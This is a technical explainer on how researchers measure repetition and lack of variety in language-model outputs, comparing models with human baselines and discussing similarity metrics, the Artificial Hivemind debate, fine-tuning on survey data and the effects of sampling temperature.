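Longer answers almost never match exactly, so researchers use looser criteria to decide whether two count as the same, based on shared wording, embeddings or a reader's judgement.

### Rules of sameness for longer texts

Measures of shared wording count the words or runs of words that two texts have in common. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. These measures take little compute and are easy to check, but they don't compare meaning.

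An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text to represent its meaning. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and compare the directions of two arrows with cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The formula doesn't set a threshold for counting two texts as the same, so researchers have to pick one.

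Alternatively, a person or a model can read both texts and judge whether the idea is the same. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same under this rule.

The rules give different results for some of GPT-4o's answers. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, GPT-4o began one answer with "One person who won the Fields Medal is Maryam Mirzakhani". Another answer began with the same eight words and then named Terence Tao. The two openings are near-duplicates in wording but name different mathematicians. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five published answers, but in a different sentence each time.

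In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) checked several measures against human judgement. Four people read 20 pairs of plot segments and decided whether the plots in each pair were similar. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the pairs exactly as the people did on average.

| Measure | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdict on whether the plots are similar | 0.85 |
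| Similarity of embeddings | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 |
| Self-BLEU, which counts shared runs of words | 0.33 |
| How well a file-compression program shrinks the texts together | 0.07 |

With only twenty pairs, the true correlation for embeddings could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The four people also agreed only moderately with one another. Still, the test gives some reason to trust a reader's judgement more than an embedding score.

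### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study of longer answers, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), relies on embeddings. It uses 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The requests include "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Name one meaning of life". More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

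For each model and request, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. Among the 25 models featured in the main text, this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The share was lower across all the models, at about 70%, partly because very small models gave more varied answers. Qwen2 0.5B averaged above 0.8 on only 20 of the 100 requests, while Qwen-Max, a commercial model from the same company, did so on 92.

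Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.863 to one another and 0.816 to those of Qwen-Max, which comes from a different company.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues took all 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. They also found that two models had returned the same slogan word for word, but both belong to the Qwen family, so this match is weaker evidence of convergence between developers than it might seem.

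Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings of model answers. They call the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and worry that people who keep seeing similar outputs will come to think more alike.

### How similar answers with different ideas are

To show that 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. In September 2026, critics replied that this baseline is too easy to exceed. Jiang and colleagues had given the critics the answers from 43 of the models, so the critics could redo much of the analysis on the original data.

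The critics got a median of 0.11 for answers to different requests, which agrees with the original figure. But such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about the effects of doubling the oxygen in the air. Two relevant answers to the same request share a subject, a language and often a length and tone, so they would be much more alike than such a pair whether models or people wrote them.

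The critics' alternative baseline uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. To find such pairs for 50 requests, the critics used a clustering algorithm to group the answers by their embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and sort them by main idea.

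| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustering) | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (original study) | – | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high.

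Much, but not all, of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request. Their pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity about 1.9 times as often as the different-idea pairs found by clustering, and 3.1 times as often as those sorted by Claude. The critics accept that this difference is real.

The threshold itself is less reliable. A pair of answers with the same idea has a higher similarity score than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The typical score for answers with different ideas also ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 depending on the request, so a score of 0.8 can be unusually high for one request and ordinary for another.

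The critics' baseline isn't neutral either. It contains only pairs with different ideas, but people who answer independently will sometimes have the same idea, so pairs of human answers might exceed 0.8 more often than the baseline pairs do. However, models wrote all the answers in the baseline. If models share a way of writing about a given subject, their answers will look alike even when the ideas differ, and human answers might be less similar. Human answers to the same requests are needed to tell which problem matters more.

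The finding about eight models has a similar gap. If each model's answers were unlike every other model's, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, those 50 would be like a random draw from the 1,250 answers. A random draw would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time, so it would include about 22 of the 25. Eight is between one and 22, but it isn't clear how many to expect from 25 writers with varied ideas of their own.

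### One river instead of two clusters

For their main example, the metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues reported that the models' answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They based this on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which leaves out most of the differences between the texts. When the critics drew such a map of the 43 models' answers, it kept only 18% to 19% of the variation.

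The critics then had Claude Fable 5 list everything each answer compared time to, for the 2,150 original answers and 750 new ones from 15 mostly newer models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers, less often than a thief (4.5%). So there was no large second cluster, only many rarer comparisons besides the river.

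This correction makes the repetition look worse. Two clusters of equal size would give a collision probability of 50%, but 92% of the 1,995 original answers that made a single comparison used the river, so the chance that two of them match is at least 0.92², or about 85%. The tail of rarer comparisons is also thinner than the total of 144 different comparisons suggests, because 66 of these appear only in the answers of one model that tended to reply with brainstormed lists.

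However, time is an extreme example. The critics asked their 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and had Claude sort a sample of the answers by their main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. The average across the topics was 39%.

The 750 new answers about time also show how much depends on the rule of sameness:

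- **Exact wording:** 118 of about 281,000 pairs were identical, or 0.04%.
- **Embeddings:** the average similarity of a pair was about 0.70, below the 0.8 threshold.
- **Judgement of the idea:** among the 617 answers with a single comparison, 73% of pairs compared time to the same thing.

All three figures are for pairs of answers pooled from all 15 models. Two people who each ask one of these models for a metaphor about time will almost never get the same text, but their answers will usually compare time to a river.

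### What neither side measured

Jiang and colleagues did not ask people to answer the requests. Writers have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that makes this comparison 90% of the time might have collapsed onto one idea or might be copying people's habits accurately. One can't calculate the collision ratio without knowing how often people make the same comparison.

The critics tried to fill this gap with a small pilot on three prompts. They recruited participants online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them as a baseline. Anyone who collects human answers now will need a way to check that people wrote them.

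The critics also reject Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the remedy requires changes in training. Jiang and colleagues based that conclusion on a test of min-p alone, and the critics found that rewording the prompt increased the variety of the embeddings.

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper. They now describe the comparison with different requests as "not a matched baseline" and say the two groups of time metaphors appear "in the 2D projection", meaning the flat map. They acknowledge that embeddings may miss some variation in creative answers and that the study does not establish what causes the similarity. The abstract still reports a "pronounced" effect and "strikingly similar outputs" from different models.

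With these qualifications, the study is good evidence that a model's answers to one request resemble one another, and that other models' answers resemble them too. It can't show that the answers are less varied than people's. The resemblance hasn't obviously faded in newer models. The critics tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. This is close to what the original study found, though the requests were different.

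### Counting distinct answers

Zhang and colleagues compared models with people, and they counted distinct answers instead of averaging similarity scores. Their benchmark has 1,100 requests. They wrote 100, covering random choices, factual questions with many correct answers, creative writing and opinions. GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 from WildChat, choosing requests that allow several good answers. Twenty models answered each request ten times at a temperature of 1.

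To sort the answers automatically, the team first judged 1,100 pairs by hand under their rule about benefit to the user. They trained a small language model as a classifier on 1,000 of these judgements and kept 100 for testing. A program takes a model's ten answers in order and compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group whose chosen member is classified as a match, and otherwise starts a new group. A model's score is the number of groups its ten answers form.

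The table gives the average score for some of the models. The third column is a lower limit on the chance that two answers fall into the same group, calculated here by assuming that each set of ten answers splits as evenly as possible.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Minimum collision probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 58% | 2.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 53% | 2.73 |
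| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 29% | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 26% | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 25% | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 10% | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 7% | 2.81 |

Small models gave more distinct answers than large ones in the Gemma family and, less regularly, in the Llama family. But a model can also be varied by giving many bad answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated a utility score, which combines variety and quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which they set at 0.8:

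utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × sum over the k answers of pⁱ⁻¹ × quality of answer i

A separate model rates quality from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier one counts as zero. With ten answers, the first has a weight of about 0.22, so a model that gave the same perfect answer every time would have a utility of only 2.2. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of all 20 models but a lower utility than GPT-4o, which suggests many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility.

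The classifier agreed with the human judgements on only 79% of the test pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix. If it wrongly matches one in ten pairs of different answers, a new idea compared with five existing groups has a 41% chance of being placed in one of them. These errors lower the scores of varied models, while the opposite error, splitting one idea into two groups, raises the scores of repetitive ones. The true differences between models may therefore be larger than those in the table.

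For the human baseline, eight of the authors answered the 100 requests the team had written. Together they gave more distinct answers than Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro did in eight tries. All eight work or study at the same institution, so Zhang and colleagues expect the general public's answers to vary even more. But these eight knew what the study was about, which may have encouraged them to avoid obvious answers.

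In one published example, the eight authors each named a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains and gave eight different names, including Jumpy, Oolong and Greg. GPT-4o's five answers were "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" twice, "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". In the Fields Medal example, two authors named Mirzakhani and the other six each named someone different. One of the 28 possible pairs therefore matched, a collision probability of 0.036. Four of GPT-4o's five answers named Mirzakhani, a collision probability of 0.6, so the collision ratio is about 17. That ratio is very rough because it rests on one matching human pair and an example the team chose to illustrate repetition.

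When the three models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, their answers were roughly as varied as the authors'. So the models could produce other answers, but these were too improbable to turn up often in separate conversations.

### Repeated plots

To study repetition in stories, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the beginning of Franz Kafka's "Give It Up" and collected 100 continuations. In Kafka's story, a man who is late for his train asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 he told him to take the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

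Two continuations would therefore share one of those two directions at least 28% of the time. The rate would be much higher if it only mattered whether the policeman helps. Whether two continuations count as the same idea depends on how much detail counts, just as an embedding score depends on a threshold.

For their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used 50 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes from Wikipedia. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote their own stories from the same prompts or opening sentences. The researchers split every story into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each segment boundary. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a plot development like the one in a later segment of the story, ignoring details such as names.

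Let p(i, j) be the share of continuations written after segment j that repeat the plot of segment i. The uniqueness score of segment i is:

score(i) = weighted average of −ln p(i, j) over all earlier segments j

The score gives more weight to continuations that start earlier in the story, because a plot development is more predictable if a model can produce it from only a short opening. The score depends little on wording. When Llama 3 paraphrased ten human stories, their scores fell by only 4% on average.

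The human stories scored significantly higher than either model's, and more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's. Llama 3's plots also appeared in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in its own. When GPT-4 wrote the alternatives, Llama 3's scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. Models from two companies thus tended to repeat the same plots, which fits the similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues found.

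The size of the gap between people and models is harder to interpret. A segment scores 3.0 if one continuation in 20 repeats it at every point. In a published example, segments score 13.82, which is −ln of one in a million and apparently the value for segments with no repeats. But 20 continuations are too few to distinguish a plot that occurs once in a hundred tries from one that occurs once in a million. A gap of 6 points therefore mostly means that more human segments than model segments had no repeats.

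Xu and colleagues encountered this limit themselves. They had GPT-4 write a story in steps, keeping the most unusual of 100 candidate segments each time. The story scored as high as a human story when they used 20 continuations, but 6.4 points lower when they used 100.

The comparison also doesn't measure how often people repeat each other. Each prompt had only one human story, which the researchers checked against continuations written by models. If nearly everyone on Reddit ended a story with the same twist and the models never used it, each of those stories would count as highly original. The prompt also has some influence, since prompts that led GPT-4 to write predictable stories tended to have more predictable human stories, with a correlation of 0.48.

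## How much people repeat each other, and when repetition is a fault

We can't tell from collision probability alone whether a model is at fault, because the right amount of repetition depends on the task. Two users who ask a chatbot for the capital of France should get the same answer, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) uses this question as an example of a task where any deviation is an error. A collision probability of 1 would be ideal there, but disastrous if the users had asked for a password, because each should get a different one.

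Most requests lie somewhere in between, and people repeat one another on those too. The American game show *Family Feud* puts its questions to panels of 100 people. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that when one panel was asked "Besides books, name something people read", 49 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Two people picked at random from that panel would agree about 42% of the time.

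Professional writers repeat one another as well. Samora (2026), in *Comparisons as Predictable as the Sunrise*, collected about 200,000 similes from popular fiction and lists "as busy as a bee" among the idioms that have lasted. After "as dry as", three nouns (bone, desert and dust) make up 43% of uses, so two such similes picked at random share a noun at least 6% of the time. Samora also reports that two similes beginning "cool as a" both end in "cucumber" 92% of the time, but the article defines its index from noun to adjective, so 92% may instead be the chance that two cucumber similes both use "cool". A model that nearly always completes "as busy as a" with "bee" may simply have learned how people write.

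### The collision ratio

The collision ratio, R, is a model's C divided by the C of the reference population, which is the people or texts we compare the model with. Skobelev and colleagues call an R above 1 mode collapse and an R below 1 over-dispersion, where the model varies more than the reference population does. If R is 2, the model has half as many effective answers as the reference population.

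*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that responses can be homogeneous only relative to some reference distribution, and that the "Artificial Hivemind" study has no human answers from which to calculate R.

The maximum possible R depends on the question. On the *Family Feud* question, a model that always answered "magazines" would have an R of only 2.4, because C can't exceed 1 and people's C is 0.42. On a question where only 1 in 10,000 pairs of people match, a model could have an R of 100 even if only 1% of pairs of its users got the same answer. R therefore shows whether a model repeats itself more than people repeat each other, but C is needed to tell how often its users get the same answer.

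### What people say first

Parikh compared the One-Word Census with records of what people say when they list members of a category. In the 20 categories that both cover, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20.

Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees but only 31% of people's. R is therefore between about 3 and 9, depending on how people's other answers were spread. The models also rarely gave some answers that many people think of first. Orange was 14% of people's first answers for fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

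Parikh also gave each model a single vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people, which suggests an R of about 4. At least one person had also given the answer in 92% of the models' votes, so the models mostly chose from the same answers as people but used far fewer of them.

The two exceptions were occupations, which was almost a tie, and countries. Two-thirds of the people (66%) named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and more often chose Japan, France or Canada. The resulting R, below 0.7, is weak evidence that models are more imaginative about countries, because the people shared a home country and models have none. If the sample had contained equal numbers of people from twenty countries, each naming their own, people's C would have been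 0.05 and the same model answers would have had an R of at least 1.9.

The human answers come from American undergraduates around 2004. Parikh expects a broader population to give more varied answers, which would raise R. People also listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh took the first, whereas the models gave only one word. The 20 categories lean towards those with an obvious typical member, so the averages may not apply to other requests.

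### Creativity tests

A typical answer is reasonable when the prompt is "Name a tree", but creativity tests call for unusual answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. The tasks were to list creative uses for objects such as a fork, write chains of associations starting from words such as "snow", and name ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible.

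Wenger and Kenett turned each participant's list into an embedding and measured the distance between lists as 1 minus their cosine similarity. For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the result. The table also shows R calculated from these distances, with and without rescaling the similarities.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | R from similarity | R after rescaling |
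|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Chains of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The models' answers were more alike on all three tests, but it is harder to say by how much. Cosine similarity can be negative, so Skobelev and colleagues shift such scores to run from 0 to 1 before calculating R. This shift reduces R on the first test from 2.1 to 1.2, though the answers are the same. With a graded score, whether R is above or below 1 is informative, but its size means little unless another study uses exactly the same scale.

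The models' individual answers were about as original as people's. They scored slightly higher on the tasks asking for creative uses and unrelated nouns, and slightly lower on the association task. A user who saw only one model's list could not have known from it that other models were producing similar ones.

Some of the similarity came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the gap between people and models shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. Form may therefore matter more than they suggest, but it doesn't explain the whole gap.

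Online participants may use chatbots to answer, which would make human answers look more uniform than they are. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of 114 participants as suspected bots or for failing attention checks. They also compared the rest with people who took the tests in person before chatbots became common. The earlier group's answers varied more on creative uses and less on the other two tests, so there was no consistent sign of chatbot use.

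Wenger and Kenett (2026) later published the study as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. The study covers only verbal tasks and commercially available models, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Opinions and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues had far more human data, from the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They grouped respondents by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then asked each model to answer as a member of one group by choosing from the listed options. They read the probability of each option directly from the model, used these probabilities to calculate C, and compared it with how often two real members of the group agreed.

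They also tested the models on programming-contest problems, using the tree-based similarity score for programs. All four models were small assistants with at most about 4 billion parameters. The table gives each model's median R before further training.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election studies | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 |
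| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 |

Three of the four models repeated themselves too much on every survey. But one of those three, Qwen 3.5 4B, wrote programs that were too varied compared with people's. Mode collapse therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

The low figures for programs should be read with some caution. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong solutions. Only 13.5% of Qwen 3.5 4B's attempts were valid Python, and the comparison leaves out the rest. The two Qwen models also ran with different default settings for reasoning.

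Other comparisons with people are also mixed, though most find too little variety in the models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measures 67 features of language and finds that models vary less than people in four of five kinds of text and more in the fifth, spoken conversation. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models playing Americans effectively used 2.79 of the six points on a rating scale, while real Americans used 4.94 (based on Shannon entropy, not C). But when two of the models played Latin Americans, their ratings of friendly feelings were at least as varied as people's.

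A model can have an R of 1 even when its answers differ from people's. If 70% of a group favors a policy and 30% opposes it, a model that reverses those shares has the same C of 0.58, so R is exactly 1. Qwen 3.5 2B's good scores on the surveys therefore don't show that its answers matched people's opinions.

### Training on human answers

Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models on real survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median R was within 10% of 1 on every survey. The models' probabilities for individual options also moved much closer to people's, so the models had learned more than how much to vary. When the researchers recalculated R using only respondents left out of the training data, the medians after full training were between 1.01 and 1.05.

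Training on human programs moved R closer to 1 for both models. R fell from 1.64 to 0.97 for Gemma 3 4B and rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.5 2B.

Smaller training sets sometimes made R worse. On the General Social Survey, Qwen 3.5 2B began with an R of 0.99, which rose as high as 2.22 before coming back down. One reason is that random errors in a model's probabilities tend to raise C. If people split evenly between yes and no, their C is 0.5. Two models trained on different small samples might put 60% on opposite answers. Their average would be correct, but each would have a C of 0.52. A consistent error can raise or lower C, depending on whether it favors answers that are already common.

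Training a model to match people's answers on one task can also make it worse at others. Jo trained a small Llama model on *Family Feud* answers. On questions it had not seen, its average distance from people's answers fell modestly, from 0.74 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. However, the model lost its ability to do creative tasks.

### How prediction error limits the gap

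Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a model's C can be from people's. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than a perfect model of those people would:

KL = sum over all answers a of p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability that a person gives answer a, and q(a) is the probability that the model does. KL is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The limit is:

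|C of the model − C of people| ≤ √KL

C is the probability that two answers match. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, so the gap in C can't exceed this distance between pairs of model answers and pairs of human answers. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the KL for pairs. Since the answers in a pair are independent, the KL for pairs is twice the KL for single answers, so the gap is at most √KL. The same argument works for any similarity score between 0 and 1.

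Suppose people split 50–50 between two options and a model splits 80–20. C is 0.5 for people and 0.68 for the model, a gap of 0.18. KL is about 0.22, which limits the gap to at most 0.47. The limit was loose in the surveys too. After training on all the data, the median KL was between 0.012 and 0.045, which allows maximum gaps of 0.11 to 0.21, but the actual median gaps were between 0.018 and 0.031.

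The limit matters because supervised fine-tuning on human answers trains a model to minimize this prediction error. If enough data brings KL close to zero, the gap in C must also close, even though the training doesn't explicitly reward variety. But the gap can be zero when KL is not, as in the example of the 70% who favor a policy.

The limit is of little use for long answers, because the KL for a whole answer adds up over its tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens, and the limit is useless once KL reaches 1, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Limits on R are weaker still, because getting from the gap to R means dividing by people's C, which is tiny for stories and essays under exact matching. Skobelev and colleagues didn't estimate KL for the programs, so the experiment is the only evidence that training helps there.

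### Which differences count

R also depends on the rule for deciding which answers count as the same, and a sensible rule depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types and specifies which differences matter in each.

Two answers to a mathematics question count as different if they use different methods. Everyone who asks how many divisors 196 has should get the answer nine, but one explanation might list them while another factors 196 into 2² × 7² and multiplies 3 by 3. Advice, such as what to give for Mother's Day, counts as different if it takes a different point of view. Stories count as different if they differ in plot, genre or setting, but not if only the vocabulary changes.

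To check these rules, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to judge 105 pairs of answers. Half the judges used the rule for the task, and half decided whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Models that applied the task's rule also agreed closely with the people who had no rule, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings. The judges weren't trained to assess mathematics, so the rule about methods remains untested.

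Increasing variety without considering the task can do harm. When Jain and colleagues used general methods for increasing variety on questions with a single correct answer, the models gave about two different answers in five tries, so at least one had to be wrong.

A single request can also need both sameness and variety. Dhingra's example is a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Facts about drug interactions and warnings about dangerous doses should be the same for everyone, but the answer should offer a range of treatments. A single R for the whole text would combine repetition that protects users with repetition that might limit their options.

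### One person, a crowd or a library

A model's R depends on whether we compare it with one person or with many. Suppose the model's C for "Name a tree" is 0.3. We ask one woman the same question every morning for a year, and assume she forgets her earlier answers, as a model does between conversations. If she says "oak" 80% of the time and spreads the rest over many trees, her C is about 0.64 and the model's R is 0.47, so the model is about half as repetitive as she is. If we instead ask several hundred strangers once each and their C is 0.1, the model's R is 3, so it is three times as repetitive as they are.

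As with a pool of models, and for the same reason, a crowd's C can't be higher than the average C of its members. A model will therefore usually look more varied compared with individuals than compared with a crowd.

The right comparison depends on what people would do without the model. If a thousand users would each have invented a toy name themselves, the model should be compared with the crowd. If they would all have copied a joke from the same joke book, it should be compared with the book, whose C may be close to 1.

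*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticizes a study for comparing two runs of one model with answers from two different people. The objection is fair if the claim is that models in general are more alike than people, so Wenger and Kenett's comparison of different models is useful. It matters less for collisions across users, because two users of one chatbot receive two runs of one model.

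Skobelev and colleagues' programming data mix the two kinds of reference. Several accepted versions by the same programmer count as separate programs, so some of the human pairs may be two programs by the same person. This probably raises people's C and makes the models look more varied than they would if every human program came from a different programmer.

Published text is the natural reference for what a model has lost since it learned to predict that text, but it's a poor stand-in for a crowd. A prolific novelist counts many times in Samora's similes, and people who never publish don't count at all. Writers also choose words to suit a scene, not to answer a question. Word frequency alone would have given the census's winning answers an average share of 12%, a third of what people's own top answers received, though the 12% is averaged over more categories. A model that copied word frequencies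 perfectly could therefore be far more varied than the people who use it.

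## What temperature and other sampling settings change

A model's collision probability depends partly on how the software draws from the model's probabilities, and developers can change that without retraining the model. The best-known control is temperature. In the standard formula, which *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

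new p(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / [p(a₁)^(1/T) + p(a₂)^(1/T) + …]

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and as T approaches 0 the draw turns into greedy decoding.

Suppose a model has four possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. At T = 2, the software takes the square root of each probability (0.894, 0.316, 0.224 and 0.224) and divides it by the sum of the four roots, 1.658. The table gives the results at three temperatures.

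| Temperature | First answer | Second | Third and fourth (each) | C | Effective number (1/C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.955 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.655 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 54.0% | 19.1% | 13.5% | 0.364 | 2.7 |

The same model gives two users the same answer 96% of the time at the lowest of these temperatures and 36% of the time at the highest, so a collision rate is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

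Temperature has much less effect when one answer has nearly all the probability. If one answer is r times as likely as another at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. At T = 2, a ratio of 8 falls to 2.8, but a ratio of 997 only falls to about 32. A model that gives one answer 99.7% of the time and three others 0.1% each at T = 1 would still give the first answer 91% of the time at T = 2, with a C of 0.84.

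Many services also cap the temperature. The maximum for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Irregular ran its main password test at 0.7. When it made ten requests at 1.0, that test's most common password still came up twice, and two others from the test came up once each. At temperature 0, the most common password came up all ten times.

Irregular judged that the passwords at temperature 1.0 did not look significantly different from those at 0.7, but ten requests are too few to tell. One of the 45 pairs matched, which gives an estimated C of 0.022, compared with 0.127 in the main test. The higher temperature may therefore have reduced collisions a good deal, though not enough to make the passwords safe.

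### Why high temperatures damage long answers

The example with four answers leaves out the tens of thousands of tokens that would make no sense. Each is very unlikely, but a high temperature raises all their probabilities at once. Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 99% and 50,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. The sensible token's probability drops to 37% at T = 1.5 and to 4% at T = 2. An equal split is the worst case, so the drop in a real model would be smaller.

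Even a small risk of sampling a nonsense token adds up over a long answer. If 1% of draws produce a nonsense token, about 87% of 200-token answers will contain at least one. The model then continues from the nonsense as if it belonged there.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attributed the incoherent text they got from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to this "unreliable tail", even when they left the model's probabilities unchanged. In its continuation of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, a professor soon tells reporters "Lunch, marge." Current models write coherently at a temperature of 1 but have the same problem at higher temperatures.

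Accuracy in mathematics drops early as temperature rises, because one wrong token can ruin a calculation. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) reported that the small model Mistral 7B solved 30% of a set of grade-school problems at a temperature of 0.7, 18% at 1.0 and none at 1.5. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced such losses to wrong draws at particular sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier to predict where a random draw is risky, then used greedy decoding there and a high temperature everywhere else, which gave a better balance of variety and accuracy.

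### How much variety temperature adds

Higher temperatures increase variety. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models answering survey questions, found that for several questions the answers collapsed to a single option at low temperatures. Higher temperatures largely prevented this but also produced more invalid responses.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for an OLMo model. At a temperature of about 1.9, the model's continuations were as varied as the training data, as measured by entropy. But more of the text fell outside the range of real continuations, and it scored lower for plausibility under a separate language model. A model's output can therefore match the variety of its training data partly by including bad text.

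Other changes can add more variety than raising the temperature does. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote less varied stories at a temperature of 1.2 than a version trained for variety did at 0.8. Raising the temperature of the specially trained version slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone, but hardly changed the range of genres. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models that reasoned in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced outputs about as varied as those of models that reasoned in English at 2.0.

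*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature of base models from 1.0 to 0.6, with a looser top-p, reduced the variety of their answers by 11% on average. By comparison, the gap in variety between a base model and a version fine-tuned to reason before answering was 62%.

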